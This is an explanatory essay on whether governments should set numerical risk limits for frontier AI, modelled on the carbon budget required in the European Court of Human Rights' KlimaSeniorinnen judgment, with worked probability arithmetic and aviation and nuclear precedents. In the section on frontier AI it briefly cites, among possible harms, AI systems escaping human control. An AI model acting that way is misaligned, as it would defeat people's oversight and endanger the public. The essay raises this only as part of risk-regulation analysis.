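# Numerical Risk Limits for Frontier AI and the Carbon Budget Precedent

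## The climate judgment and the question it raises for AI

*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* is the first judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights found that a state had breached the European Convention on Human Rights by doing too little to limit climate change. The Court hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. On 9 April 2024 its Grand Chamber, a panel of seventeen judges that hears the most important cases, ruled in favour of an association of older Swiss women. Among other failings, the Court found that Switzerland had never calculated how much greenhouse gas it could still emit, and it doubted that a state could regulate climate change effectively without such a figure.

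Governments that want to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time, face a similar gap. Ministers and companies talk about severe risks but mostly don't say how much risk would be too much. If a state can't protect people from heatwaves without a number, can it protect them from AI without one? Such a number could cap the probability of catastrophe, what models can do, or the computing power that goes into them. No court appears to have applied the climate judgment to AI, so any argument for doing so has to rest on the judgment's text. That text needs careful reading, because the judges asked for less than a one-line summary of the case suggests.

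### What a state owes people under Articles 2 and 8

A positive obligation requires a state to act to protect people, including from private companies and technological hazards. Many other human rights obligations are prohibitions, such as those against torture and censorship. The Court derives positive obligations from Article 2 of the Convention, which protects the right to life, and Article 8, which protects private and family life and the home.

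Before turning to climate, the Court summarised the relevant law, much of which came from environmental cases. A state must have rules for dangerous activities, covering who may run them and under what supervision. It must fit those rules to the level of risk and enforce them. It must also study harmful effects beforehand and give people the information they need to judge the danger to themselves. The Court has never required complete data for this. A government may decide without measuring every aspect of a problem, provided it can predict and evaluate the harmful effects in advance.

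The Court leaves a state largely free to decide how to do all this. This latitude, called the margin of appreciation, is normally wide in environmental cases. The judges ask whether the government acted with due diligence and considered the competing interests, rather than working out what it should have done. They accept that nobody can require it to do the impossible or to use its resources disproportionately.

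The Court gave states a wide margin in choosing how to fight climate change, such as through a carbon tax, a subsidy or a building code, but a reduced margin in deciding whether to fight it and what aims to set. The judges based this distinction on the gravity of the threat, the danger that the damage becomes irreversible, states' poor record so far, and a general consensus about the stakes, backed by commitments to carbon neutrality that the states had themselves accepted. The last ground is important because it let the Court take the aim from the states' own promises instead of having to find it elsewhere.

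### The women, the heatwaves and the gaps in Swiss law

The association formed in 2016. Its name means roughly "Senior Women for Climate Protection Switzerland", and by the time of the judgment it had more than 2,000 members with an average age of 73. Four members, born between 1931 and 1942, also sued in their own names. One had collapsed in the heat on her balcony, and another planned her days around the weather forecast. They submitted data showing that heatwaves are associated with more illness and death, particularly among older women.

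In November 2016 the women asked the Federal Council (the Swiss cabinet) and three other federal bodies to plan for emissions at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020 and at least 50% below by 2030. The environment department refused, saying their real aim was a worldwide reduction in CO2. Two Swiss courts then ruled against them, in 2018 and 2020. Those courts held that the women were not affected intensely enough to sue, Wewerinke-Singh (2025) recounts in *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*.

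The Strasbourg court partly agreed. To count as a victim of climate change, an individual must show intense exposure to its effects and a pressing need for personal protection, and none of the four women met that test. The association, however, had standing. The Court asked whether it was lawfully established, whether its statutes committed it to defending the human rights of its members or others affected, and whether it genuinely represented people at risk. The association did not have to show that any member would have qualified individually. This easier route may apply only to climate cases. Wewerinke-Singh points to *Cannavacciuolo*, a 2025 case about toxic waste dumping in Italy, in which the Court declined to extend it.

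As for what Switzerland had legislated, the picture on 14 February 2024, the date at which the judges fixed their assessment, was a patchwork.

| Period | Swiss law | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | CO2 Act of 2011: emissions 20% below 1990 levels by 2020 | A government assessment of 2009 had put the cut that industrialised countries needed at 25–40%, and Switzerland missed even the 20% |
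| 2021–2024 | Stopgap revision: a further 1.5% a year | It ran out at the end of 2024 |
| 2025–2030 | No targets in force | A gap of six years |
| 2031–2050 | Climate Act: 75% below 1990 levels by 2040, net zero by 2050 | Not yet in force, with the concrete measures still to come |

The gap in the legislation arose because voters rejected a new CO2 Act in a June 2021 referendum. Parliament had passed the Act with a 50% reduction target for 2030. The Government told the Court that citizens had objected to the means and not to the goal. It also played down the missed 2020 target, since emissions that year were 19% below the 1990 level instead of 20%. The Court looked at the average for 2013 to 2020, which was only about 11% below the 1990 level. It also did not accept that the referendum excused the gap, because a state is responsible for its laws however it makes them.

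The women had relied on the right to life (Article 2) as well as on Article 8. Article 2 applies only where there is a "real and imminent" risk to life, and the Court thought it "more questionable" that the Swiss shortcomings had created such a risk. It left the point open and decided under Article 8 alone (paragraphs 536 to 538). Article 8 requires only serious effects on health, well-being or quality of life, and in some earlier cases exposure to a serious environmental risk was enough, without proof that anyone had fallen ill. The Court still applied the Article 2 principles, because the duties under the two articles largely overlap. An association can therefore win without proving an imminent risk to its members' lives, and can still rely on the case-law about activities that endanger life.

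### Five requirements, one of them a number

From these principles the Court drew up a list, in paragraph 550, of what it will look for. It examines whether a state's authorities have had "due regard" to the need to:

- (a) set a date for reaching carbon neutrality and the total carbon budget that remains until then, or use an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions;
- (b) set interim targets and pathways, by sector or otherwise, that could in principle achieve the national goal;
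- (c) show evidence of whether the country is meeting those targets;
- (d) keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence;
- (e) act in good time and consistently, both in writing the rules and in carrying them out.

A carbon budget, in point (a), is the total CO2 that the world or a country may still emit for a stated chance of keeping warming below a stated limit. The Court also allows "another equivalent method of quantification of future GHG [greenhouse gas] emissions", so a state can choose its method, but the method must produce a quantity of emissions. A strategy paper that only states intentions would not be enough, and on this wording neither would a net-zero date with no figure for the country's emissions before then.

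The Court asked Switzerland for a figure in tonnes of gas, which measures a cause of the harm. It did not ask Switzerland to state the probability that a woman of 80 dies in a heatwave, or to say what probability would be acceptable. A carbon budget does involve probability, because someone has to decide how sure they want to be of staying under the temperature limit. The judges did not make that choice, and tied the figure to existing climate commitments.

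Under paragraph 551, the Court assesses a state's performance on the list as a whole, so a shortcoming on a single point will not necessarily put the state outside its margin of appreciation. Beyond the list, states must also take measures to adapt to the warming that is already happening, give the public access to the relevant studies, and provide procedures through which those affected can have their views considered.

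### "No established methodology"

The applicants had supplied their own estimate of Switzerland's remaining carbon budget. They started from the global budget published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and gave everyone in the world an equal share from 2020 onwards. On that basis, Switzerland had 0.44 billion tonnes of CO2 left for a 67% chance of holding warming to 1.5 °C, or 0.33 billion tonnes for an 83% chance. If the country cut its emissions by 34% by 2030 and by 75% by 2040, it would use up the larger amount by around 2034 and the smaller by 2030. The applicants had also commissioned an expert report that applied the method of the 2012 policy brief the Government relied on to newer IPCC figures. It put the remaining budget at 381 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent from the start of 2022, which Swiss plans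 would exhaust between 2030 and 2033.

The Government replied that there was no established method for determining a country's carbon budget or its "fair share" of the global effort. It conceded that it had set no budget, but said that Swiss policy came close to one and rested on internal assessments and on Switzerland's pledges under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. It dismissed the applicants' studies of fair shares as partly subjective.

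The argument had some force. There are several ways to divide a global budget among countries, each reflecting a view of fairness, and the Government could point out that Climate Action Tracker, one of the research groups the applicants cited, had acknowledged that no single agreed framework existed. The Court did not decide which method was right, and it expressly left the dispute over the studies unresolved. It answered (paragraphs 570 to 572) that disagreement about the method does not excuse having no figure. It was "not convinced" that a state could have an effective climate framework without quantifying its emission limits, "through a carbon budget or otherwise". The IPCC had stressed the importance of carbon budgets, and pledges under the Paris Agreement could hardly make up for the lack of one. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already rejected the claim of impossibility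 in *Neubauer* (2021), relying on the treaty principle that states act on the basis of equity and according to their capabilities. The European Union's climate law also provides for indicative budgets, so other governments were evidently able to set them.

In paragraph 572, the judges criticize the absence of any domestic measure "attempting to quantify" the remaining budget. On that wording, a government that had published a rough and contestable estimate would have been in a better position than one that had published nothing.

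It is unclear from the text of the judgment whether Switzerland would have lost because of the missing number alone. The Court's conclusion listed it as one of several "critical lacunae" and mentioned the missed targets right after it, and the assessment in paragraph 551 is an overall one. The Court also left Switzerland to decide the size of the number. Wewerinke-Singh contrasts this with the Dutch Supreme Court's 2019 *Urgenda* judgment, which was more prescriptive about emission cuts.

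Even so, Judge Tim Eicke wrote in his separate opinion that the majority had gone much too far. He accused his colleagues of judicial legislation and of creating, in effect, a right to a healthy environment that the Convention does not contain. In his view, elected bodies should set climate policy. Wewerinke-Singh, who took part in the case as an intervener, replies that the majority's restraint about the emissions target greatly weakens the complaint about democracy. That seems fair regarding the size of the target, but it does less to answer Eicke's more basic objection to the existence of the duty.

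The aftermath of the judgment suggests that a duty to quantify is easier to announce than to enforce. The Committee of Ministers, in which Council of Europe governments supervise compliance with judgments, first reviewed the case in March 2025. By then Switzerland had a revised CO2 Act with targets up to 2030, and Swissinfo reported that the Committee noted an initial carbon budget "with interest" and wanted to know more about the method. The Swiss government maintained that it had already complied and that carbon budgets were scientifically contested. In September 2025, according to the applicants' organisation, KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz (2025), the Committee stopped pressing for a budget in line with 1.5 °C and invited Switzerland to set up a national body to monitor progress. The Federal Council refused on 30 September 2026. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) places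 this refusal in a longer pattern of resistance. The Committee is still supervising the case and will review it again by December 2027 at the latest, according to Blick's *«Aînées pour le climat»*.

### Frontier AI and three kinds of threshold

The models that count as frontier AI change over time. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use a British government definition that covers general-purpose models and systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones. When they wrote, those were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, which later models have surpassed. The harms they consider include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists acquiring biological weapons with a model's help and, more speculatively, AI systems escaping human control and causing large-scale harm. They think much of the danger could come from a small number of company decisions,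 such as whether to begin a large training run or release a model. People often call such harms catastrophes, but they don't agree on how much harm the word implies. One writer may mean a thousand deaths and another human extinction, so a limit on "catastrophe" is unclear until someone states the minimum harm that counts.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of number that a regulator could set, and they differ in how close they come to the harm.

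A compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which duties apply, is furthest from it. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Developers can measure computation easily and know early on roughly how much they will use. But computation is a very imperfect guide to risk, and the authors would use the threshold only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A compute cap, an amount that developers may not exceed, would be a much stronger measure.

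A capability threshold is a defined ability of a model that triggers safeguards or a stop, such as the ability to guide someone through acquiring a biological weapon. Testers can check for such abilities, though less easily than they can count operations, and by 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies built around them. But whether such an ability leads to deaths also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well prepared everyone else is.

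A risk threshold limits the estimated probability of a defined harm, in a defined period or per defined activity. For example, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider this the ideal kind of limit because it concerns the harm itself, but they do not trust it yet. Past incidents are few, nobody understands well why these systems fail, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know about the models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. They advise defining risk thresholds anyway, using them to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for actual decisions.

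None of the three closely matches the Swiss case. Tonnes of CO2 can be counted, and cumulative emissions track warming closely, in a relationship the IPCC describes as nearly linear. Training computation can also be counted, but it is a poor indicator of danger. The probability of catastrophe is what people want to limit, but no instrument measures it.

### How to read a probability

Regulators usually write small probabilities as powers of ten. Koessler and colleagues cite two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ (one in ten thousand) per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁶ (one in a million).

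The aviation limit is a thousand times smaller than the lowest nuclear figure, but this doesn't make it a thousand times stricter, because it applies per hour of flight and the nuclear figure applies per year of operation. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets the aviation limit has a yearly probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶, three times the lowest nuclear figure. Even these yearly figures aren't comparable, because the aviation limit is for the loss of an aircraft and the nuclear figure is for the death of a person on the ground.

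So a probability limit has to specify a harm, and the number depends on how broadly the regulator defines that harm. American rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with one limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three together. The new limit allows about the same total risk even though the number is more than three times as large, because the three old limits add up to 90 × 10⁻⁶. Where the harm occurs can matter too. The American nuclear regulator considers individuals within one mile of a plant and the wider population within fifty miles, whereas an AI model sold worldwide could contribute to harm anywhere.

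The period matters just as much. If the chance of disaster is 1% a year for fifty years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39%. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of twelve months might suit the business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so the harm from a model released today might fall outside that period.

A numerical limit also has to specify whose risk it describes. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, the paper proposes usually counting only the increase that AI causes, in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from sharks. The size of that increase depends on the baseline. If a company measures its model against a world in which its competitors are about to release equally dangerous ones, its own contribution can look negligible, and every competitor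 can make the same calculation. A limit of 10⁻⁴ a year could apply to one model, to one company or to everybody who trains such models. Ten companies that each cause an independent risk of that size expose the public to a total risk of about 10⁻³ a year.

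## How a carbon budget is calculated, and what a budget of probability would need

The carbon budget that the Strasbourg judges wanted from Switzerland is a share of a global budget, which climate scientists can calculate with a few lines of arithmetic because warming rises nearly in proportion to cumulative CO2 emissions. A tonne emitted in 1960 adds about as much warming as a tonne emitted next year, wherever each is emitted. In the 2021 volume of its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6), the IPCC estimated that each 1,000 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt) of CO2 causes 0.45 °C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27 °C to 0.63 °C.

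The main difficulty in setting up a similar budget for the probability of an AI catastrophe would be finding the inputs, since the arithmetic is easy.

### From a temperature limit to a number of tonnes

Five estimates go into the carbon calculation, as Rogelj (2021), in *A deep dive into the IPCC’s updated carbon budget numbers*, explains. (He has helped to produce these budgets since the early 2010s.) They are the warming so far, the warming per tonne of CO2, the warming still to come after CO2 emissions reach net zero, the warming from everything other than CO2, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost, which releases carbon of its own. As a formula:

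remaining budget = (warming limit − warming so far − non-CO2 warming − warming after net zero) ÷ (warming per tonne of CO2) − feedbacks

The IPCC's best estimate of the warming after net zero is nil, so that term usually drops out.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh et al., 2026) reruns the IPCC's method on new data. For a limit of 1.5 °C, it starts with the 1.24 °C of warming that human activity had caused on average over 2016–2025. It allows another 0.10 °C for expected warming from sources other than CO2, which leaves 0.16 °C. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt, about 360 Gt of CO2 emitted from the middle of that decade onward would cause that much warming. People emitted 213 Gt between then and the end of 2025, and feedbacks take off another 7 Gt (the IPCC's 26 Gt per degree of further warming, times the 0.26 °C between 1.24 and 1.5). The paper puts the remaining budget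 at about 130 Gt at the start of 2026, while the rounded inputs give nearer 140, presumably because the paper's calculation used more decimal places. At the 2025 rate of 42 Gt a year, the world would emit 130 Gt in a little more than three years.

That amount gives only an even chance of success. The chance reflects uncertainty about the slope of the line. If the true slope is 0.63 °C per 1,000 Gt, at the top of the IPCC's likely range, the same 0.16 °C allows about 254 Gt instead of 360, and the two deductions leave only 34 Gt. This rough result is close to the published budget of 30 Gt for an 83% chance. A higher chance of success requires planning for a more sensitive climate, which means a smaller budget.

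| Chance of staying below 1.5 °C | Chance of exceeding it | AR6 budget from the start of 2020 | 2026 update, from the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | one in two | 500 Gt | 130 Gt |
| 67% | one in three | 400 Gt | 80 Gt |
| 83% | about one in six | 300 Gt | 30 Gt |

A budget with a "67% chance" of meeting the limit accepts a one-in-three chance of missing it. Rogelj describes both the warming limit and the likelihood as normative choices, so climate science can't settle them. He also offers a gentler reading of the odds, in which a 50% budget means that governments will have to tighten their policies later in one case out of two. This makes failure much less severe, because a government that finds the climate more sensitive than it had hoped can still cut emissions faster. Nobody could tighten policies after human extinction, so we can't infer what chance of failure would be tolerable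 for AI from the one-in-three chance that looks tolerable for 1.5 °C.

The percentages reflect only uncertainty about the slope and the extra feedbacks, the IPCC explains in a note to its table of budgets. They leave out uncertainty about the warming after net zero, which could shift the budget by 420 Gt either way, nearly as much as the whole 500 Gt. When Forster and colleagues allow for this and for other gaps, some budgets for low limits and high chances of success turn negative, which means the world is already committed to exceeding the limit, even if emissions stop tomorrow. All the budgets also assume large cuts in other pollution, including a fall of about half in methane between 2020 and 2050. The budget can move by around 200 Gt depending on how far governments achieve these cuts.

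The budget also changes as researchers learn more. After adjusting for emissions in between, the 1.5 °C budget in AR6 was about 300 Gt larger than the one in the IPCC's 2013 report, because scientists no longer let their models' errors about the past carry over into projections. By 2026 it had shrunk by about 370 Gt. Emissions account for about 250 Gt of that, and the rest came mostly from better modelling of aerosols, particles that cool the planet and are now declining, along with a slightly higher estimate of the warming so far. Experts using much the same science still differ. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026) puts the 50% budget at 170 Gt, about 30% above the other new estimate. The Court evidently accepts a number that is uncertain and gets revised, since it asks states to set one and keep it up to date.

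### Switzerland's slice

Giving every person alive an equal share of the global carbon budget reproduces the two Swiss figures in the judgment. Switzerland had about 8.6 million inhabitants in 2020 and the world about 7.8 billion, so the Swiss share is 0.11%. That share of 400 Gt is 0.44 Gt, for a 67% chance, and the same share of 300 Gt is 0.33 Gt, for an 83% chance. The equal split is a decision about allocation and involves no climate science.

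The applicants themselves told the European Court of Human Rights that equal shares per head were not a valid way to set a national contribution, because countries with greater means and responsibility are expected to do more under the Paris Agreement. By their reckoning, Switzerland would have to cut its emissions to 160% to 200% below the 1990 level by 2030, for only a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. A country cannot cut its domestic emissions by more than 100%, so Switzerland would have to pay for reductions abroad. The applicants used the equal-shares figure to show that Swiss plans were inadequate even by a more lenient standard.

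The choice of rule therefore matters far more than a small change in the slope. Equal shares per person leave Switzerland 0.44 Gt, while a rule that weighs wealth and responsibility can leave it with a negative budget. Sharing by current emissions gives Switzerland almost the same budget as sharing by population, since the Government put the Swiss share of global emissions at around 0.1%, but it would give a much larger budget to a country with high emissions per head.

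A budget also limits total emissions, which the climate responds to, while a target for a single year does not. Andrew Jackson and Orla Kelleher make this point about Ireland in *Quantifying Fair Share Carbon Budgets* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Irish law required emissions in 2030 to be 51% below those in 2018, which many different pathways could achieve. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and has to reach 49 by the twelfth year. If it cuts to 49 in the first year and stays there, it emits 588 units over the twelve years. If it waits until the last year to cut, it emits 1,149, nearly twice as much, and still meets the target.

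### The same arithmetic for a probability

A risk budget limits the probability of catastrophe across all actors over a whole period. Here, a catastrophe means an event, caused at least partly by frontier AI, that kills at least a million people. The arithmetic would be the same if the threshold were a thousand deaths or extinction, though the sensible limits would be very different. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any published proposal.

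Call the probability of such a catastrophe in year t, if none has happened before, p_t. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − p_t. The chance of getting through the whole period is the product of all the yearly chances, and it has to stay high enough:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_T) ≥ 1 − P

P is the highest probability that the government will accept over the T years. Choosing P is a separate and much harder question. The example here uses 1% over 25 years because it keeps the arithmetic simple.

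Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to track. Each year then uses −ln(1 − p_t) of the budget, and the total must not exceed −ln(1 − P). For small probabilities, −ln(1 − p_t) is approximately p_t, so the yearly percentages can simply be added up until they reach 1%.

Spread evenly, a 1% budget over 25 years allows about 0.04% a year, or 1 in 2,500. A single year at 0.5% uses half the budget, and the other 24 years would then have to average about 0.02% each. If developers bring out 20 major releases a year, and these carry all the risk equally, the budget has to cover 500 releases, at about 2 in 100,000 each. Ten releases with a 1-in-1,000 risk each, which a company could easily regard as small, would use up the whole industry's budget for the 25 years.

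The Irish problem has a counterpart here. Under a law requiring the annual risk to fall from 0.1% today to 0.01% in year 25, developers could reach the lower figure immediately or wait until the final year. The risk over the whole period would be about 0.25% in the first case and about 2.4% in the second, but a regulator who checked only the final year could not tell the two apart.

The philosopher Toby Ord expressed a large risk as one cumulative figure in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports his very rough estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, within the next 100 years. Ord's figure covers every cause and estimates the risk people face, whereas a budget would set how much risk they will accept. But it has the form a budget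 needs, which is one probability for one long period. One in six over a century is about 0.18% a year, and at that rate a 1% budget for the same kind of harm would last five and a half years.

### What carbon has and risk lacks

So the formula works. A usable budget also needs several things from outside the formula, and for carbon most of them exist.

| What a budget needs | CO2 | Probability of an AI catastrophe |
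|---|---|---|
| An agreed limit | The Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C and "well below" 2 °C; the chance of success remains a choice | No agreed size of harm, period or probability |
| A quantity that adds up | Tonnes | −ln(1 − p), as long as each estimate allows for overlap with the others |
| A stable conversion factor | 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt, likely between 0.27 and 0.63 | None; the risk of a release varies with the model, its safeguards and its users |
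| A record of what has gone | 2,390 Gt from 1850 to 2019, give or take 10% | Past estimates, with no physical quantity to check them against |
| A rule for dividing it | In dispute | In dispute, and some risks arise only from several actors together |

The largest gap is probably the lack of a conversion factor. Climate scientists are unsure of theirs by a factor of a little over two, which is enough to make the difference between a budget of 30 Gt and one of 130 Gt. For AI, nobody can state a probability of catastrophe per unit of computation, which is the obvious thing to count. A government would have to estimate the risk of each release separately, so the budget would be only as accurate as 500 individual judgements.

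The carbon record isn't perfect either. Countries' own inventories put global greenhouse gas emissions in 2023 at 45.7 Gt of CO2 equivalent, while Forster and colleagues estimate 56.3 Gt, mostly because governments credit themselves with the extra growth of managed forests. That is a large discrepancy for a measurable quantity, but outsiders can find it, trace it to an accounting convention and check the total against the concentration of CO2 in the air, which was 425.6 parts per million in 2025. If an AI company records a catastrophe risk of 2 in 100,000 for a release and the true risk is 2 in 1,000, the year will most likely end without a catastrophe either way, so the outcome is unlikely to expose the error.

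Even many years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about the risk. Suppose experts think a certain type of model is equally likely to carry a 1% annual risk of catastrophe or none. Their estimate for the first year is 0.5%. After twenty years without a catastrophe, their estimate for the next year should fall only to about 0.45%.

A budget of probability is harder to divide than a carbon budget because risks can overlap, whereas different countries' emissions simply add up. If ten companies each carry a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, their combined risk is about 1 in 1,000 only if they fail independently. If all ten would fail together, for instance because they copied the same faulty safeguard, the combined risk is still only 1 in 10,000. A regulator who adds up the companies' risks will therefore overstate the total, though this errs on the side of caution.

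Shared mistakes in the estimates have the opposite effect and are more dangerous. Suppose all 500 releases pass the same safety tests, and each company reports a risk of 2 in 100,000 per release. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the tests miss a whole type of failure, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 1,000 for every release, the risk over the 25 years is about 4.8%. That is almost five times the budget, even though each company has stayed within its allowance.

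Carbon budgets also face a shared error. If the climate is more sensitive than expected, every tonne does more damage. The IPCC deals with this by attaching a likelihood to the whole budget rather than to each tonne. A risk budget should probably work the same way. Someone would have to assess all the releases together, including the chance that every company's tests share a flaw, which no company can see from its own figures. A joint assessment would also cover risks that don't come from any single company's model, such as an attacker using one company's model to plan an attack and another's to carry it out.

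The allowance would also have to be shared among countries. Equal shares per head would give the United States, home to many of the leading developers, about 4% of the world's budget. Switzerland would get 0.11%, or roughly 1 in 100,000 over 25 years, which is half of what a single release gets in the example above. Most of the budget would go to countries that train no frontier models. They might sell their shares, or prefer to leave them unused because their people are exposed to the harm too. Sharing by current activity would favour the countries already taking the most risk. Switzerland and its pensioners had the same arguments over tonnes of carbon dioxide, but there is less information to settle them for AI risk.

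Risk is easier to manage than CO2 in one respect. A tonne of CO2 causes the same warming however it is emitted, but a developer can make a model safer before releasing it. Governments can also lower the risk without changing the model, for instance by stockpiling vaccines or repairing weaknesses in a power grid. The closest equivalent in a carbon budget is cutting methane, which leaves more room for CO2. Safety measures could make much more room for AI releases. They also give companies a reason to exaggerate what their safeguards achieve, since a lower risk estimate allows more releases.

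### Does a risk that came to nothing still count?

Much of the CO2 that people emitted decades ago is still in the air and adds to today's warming. A country that has used up its share has what the Verfassungsblog article calls a "carbon debt". It can reduce that debt by removing CO2 from the atmosphere, but only very slowly. Climate Analytics, a research institute quoted in the article, thinks only about 0.05 °C of warming per decade might be reversible, even under optimistic assumptions.

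Suppose developers used half of the 1% budget in year 2 and no harm resulted. That risk would leave no detectable trace, and nobody could remove it afterwards. Someone deciding in year 20 whether to allow a release with a risk of 1 in 100,000 might fairly object that the earlier risk should not restrict them, since refusing the release would protect nobody from what developers did in year 2. This objection fails for carbon because past emissions are part of the present danger.

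The argument against resetting the budget is that people agreed to a 1% risk for the whole period, and a government that resets it after every year that goes well can exceed that limit without admitting it. If the government allows a 0.5% risk each year because all the previous years went well, the risk over 25 years, seen from the start, is about 12%. The budget makes sense as a commitment made in advance, and it stops governments from using their luck with one risk to excuse the next. But unlike a carbon budget, it does not describe a physical state of the world in year 20, and a government that followed it mechanically could end up banning a release that makes people safer overall.

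Some AI risk does persist after a model's release, however. A company can't recall a model once people have downloaded their own copies, and slow projects such as building a biological weapon may cause harm years later. This delayed risk resembles the warming that may still come after net zero, which the IPCC estimates at roughly zero. Nobody has good grounds for assuming that the delayed risk from AI is also zero. A risk budget would have to count all the harm a model might contribute to on the day it is released, or else count the risk from all models still in use each year. If it did only the second, a company could release a dangerous model in the last year of the budget period, and nearly all of that model's risk would go uncounted.

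## How safety-critical industries set and use numerical risk limits

Regulators have limited the probability of aircraft crashes, reactor accidents and chemical explosions for decades. Aviation has a small version of the risk budget described above, in which regulators divided a total for the whole aircraft among its possible failures. Most of these limits started from a death rate that people already tolerated. Their legal force varies considerably, and some of the best-known limits are not binding.

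### Aviation: sharing out one accident per million hours

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour began with accident records, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in its guidance to manufacturers of large aircraft. Airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million hours of flight, and failures of the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse, so the whole aircraft gets 10⁻⁷ per hour for accidents that its systems cause. Nobody can check that total until engineers have analysed every system together. The guidance therefore assumes, and admits that this is arbitrary, that about 100 different failures could each destroy the aircraft. Each gets an equal share:

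10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The limit of one in a billion per flight-hour covers a single failure condition, one particular way for the systems to fail. If an aircraft had a hundred of these, each exactly at the limit, and flew 3,000 hours a year, the chance of a system failure causing a crash would be about 3 in 10,000 a year. The certification standard requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and the one-in-a-billion figure appears only in the guidance on how to comply.

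To get an aircraft certified, the manufacturer lists what each system does, works out what would happen if it failed, and grades how severe that would be. A catastrophic failure may occur at most once in 10⁹ flight-hours, a hazardous one once in 10⁷ and a major one once in 10⁵. No flight-test programme could confirm the catastrophic limit, since it would take about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate of the whole from the failure rates of its parts. If an aircraft can fly with any one of its three hydraulic systems, and each fails independently once in 1,000 hours, the probability that all three fail in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 10⁻⁹.

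That multiplication is valid only if the three hydraulic systems fail independently. In July 1989, the fan of a DC-10's tail engine broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments cut the lines of all three systems at once. The crew crash-landed at Sioux City, and more than 110 of the 296 people on board died.

Alongside numerical limits, regulators set deterministic requirements, which oblige a design to survive a specified event whatever its probability. Under the European standard, no single failure may be catastrophic, however rare the manufacturer calculates it to be. An aircraft must also be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, a rule that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) gives as a classic example of a deterministic requirement.

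Aviation has the most famous number in safety engineering, but its regulators assign no failure probability to software, the component that most resembles an AI model. Code doesn't wear out like a pump, and engineers have no accepted way to estimate how often an undiscovered error will cause a crash. Regulators instead ask for a more rigorous development process when software is more critical.

### American nuclear power: a tenth of one percent

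The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, took years to agree on its numbers and then gave them much less force. Hossein Nourbakhsh recounts this history in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). There was no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until October 1975, when the *Reactor Safety Study* introduced probabilistic risk assessment. This method computes the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the individual failures that lead to it. For example, analysts draw an event tree of everything that could follow a burst pipe and a fault tree for each safety system that should respond, then multiply the probabilities along each branch.

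After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a trial set of limits based partly on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a large plant's yearly output. The committee suggested that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, with a goal of fewer than two.

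The final policy of August 1986 took its numbers from ordinary deaths instead:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

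At the time, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The two objectives therefore come to roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The Commission judged that 0.1% was low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern about it, and it added that a somewhat larger risk would not necessarily be significant. (The ten miles replaced the fifty in a trial version of 1983, because most of the exposure would occur close to the plant.)

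Neither objective depends on how many people live nearby, so a plant beside a city has to meet the same figures as one in a desert, although an accident near the city could kill far more people. The objectives also leave out contaminated land. In 1983 the Commission excluded sabotage because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, which is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the method to the deliberate misuse of AI.

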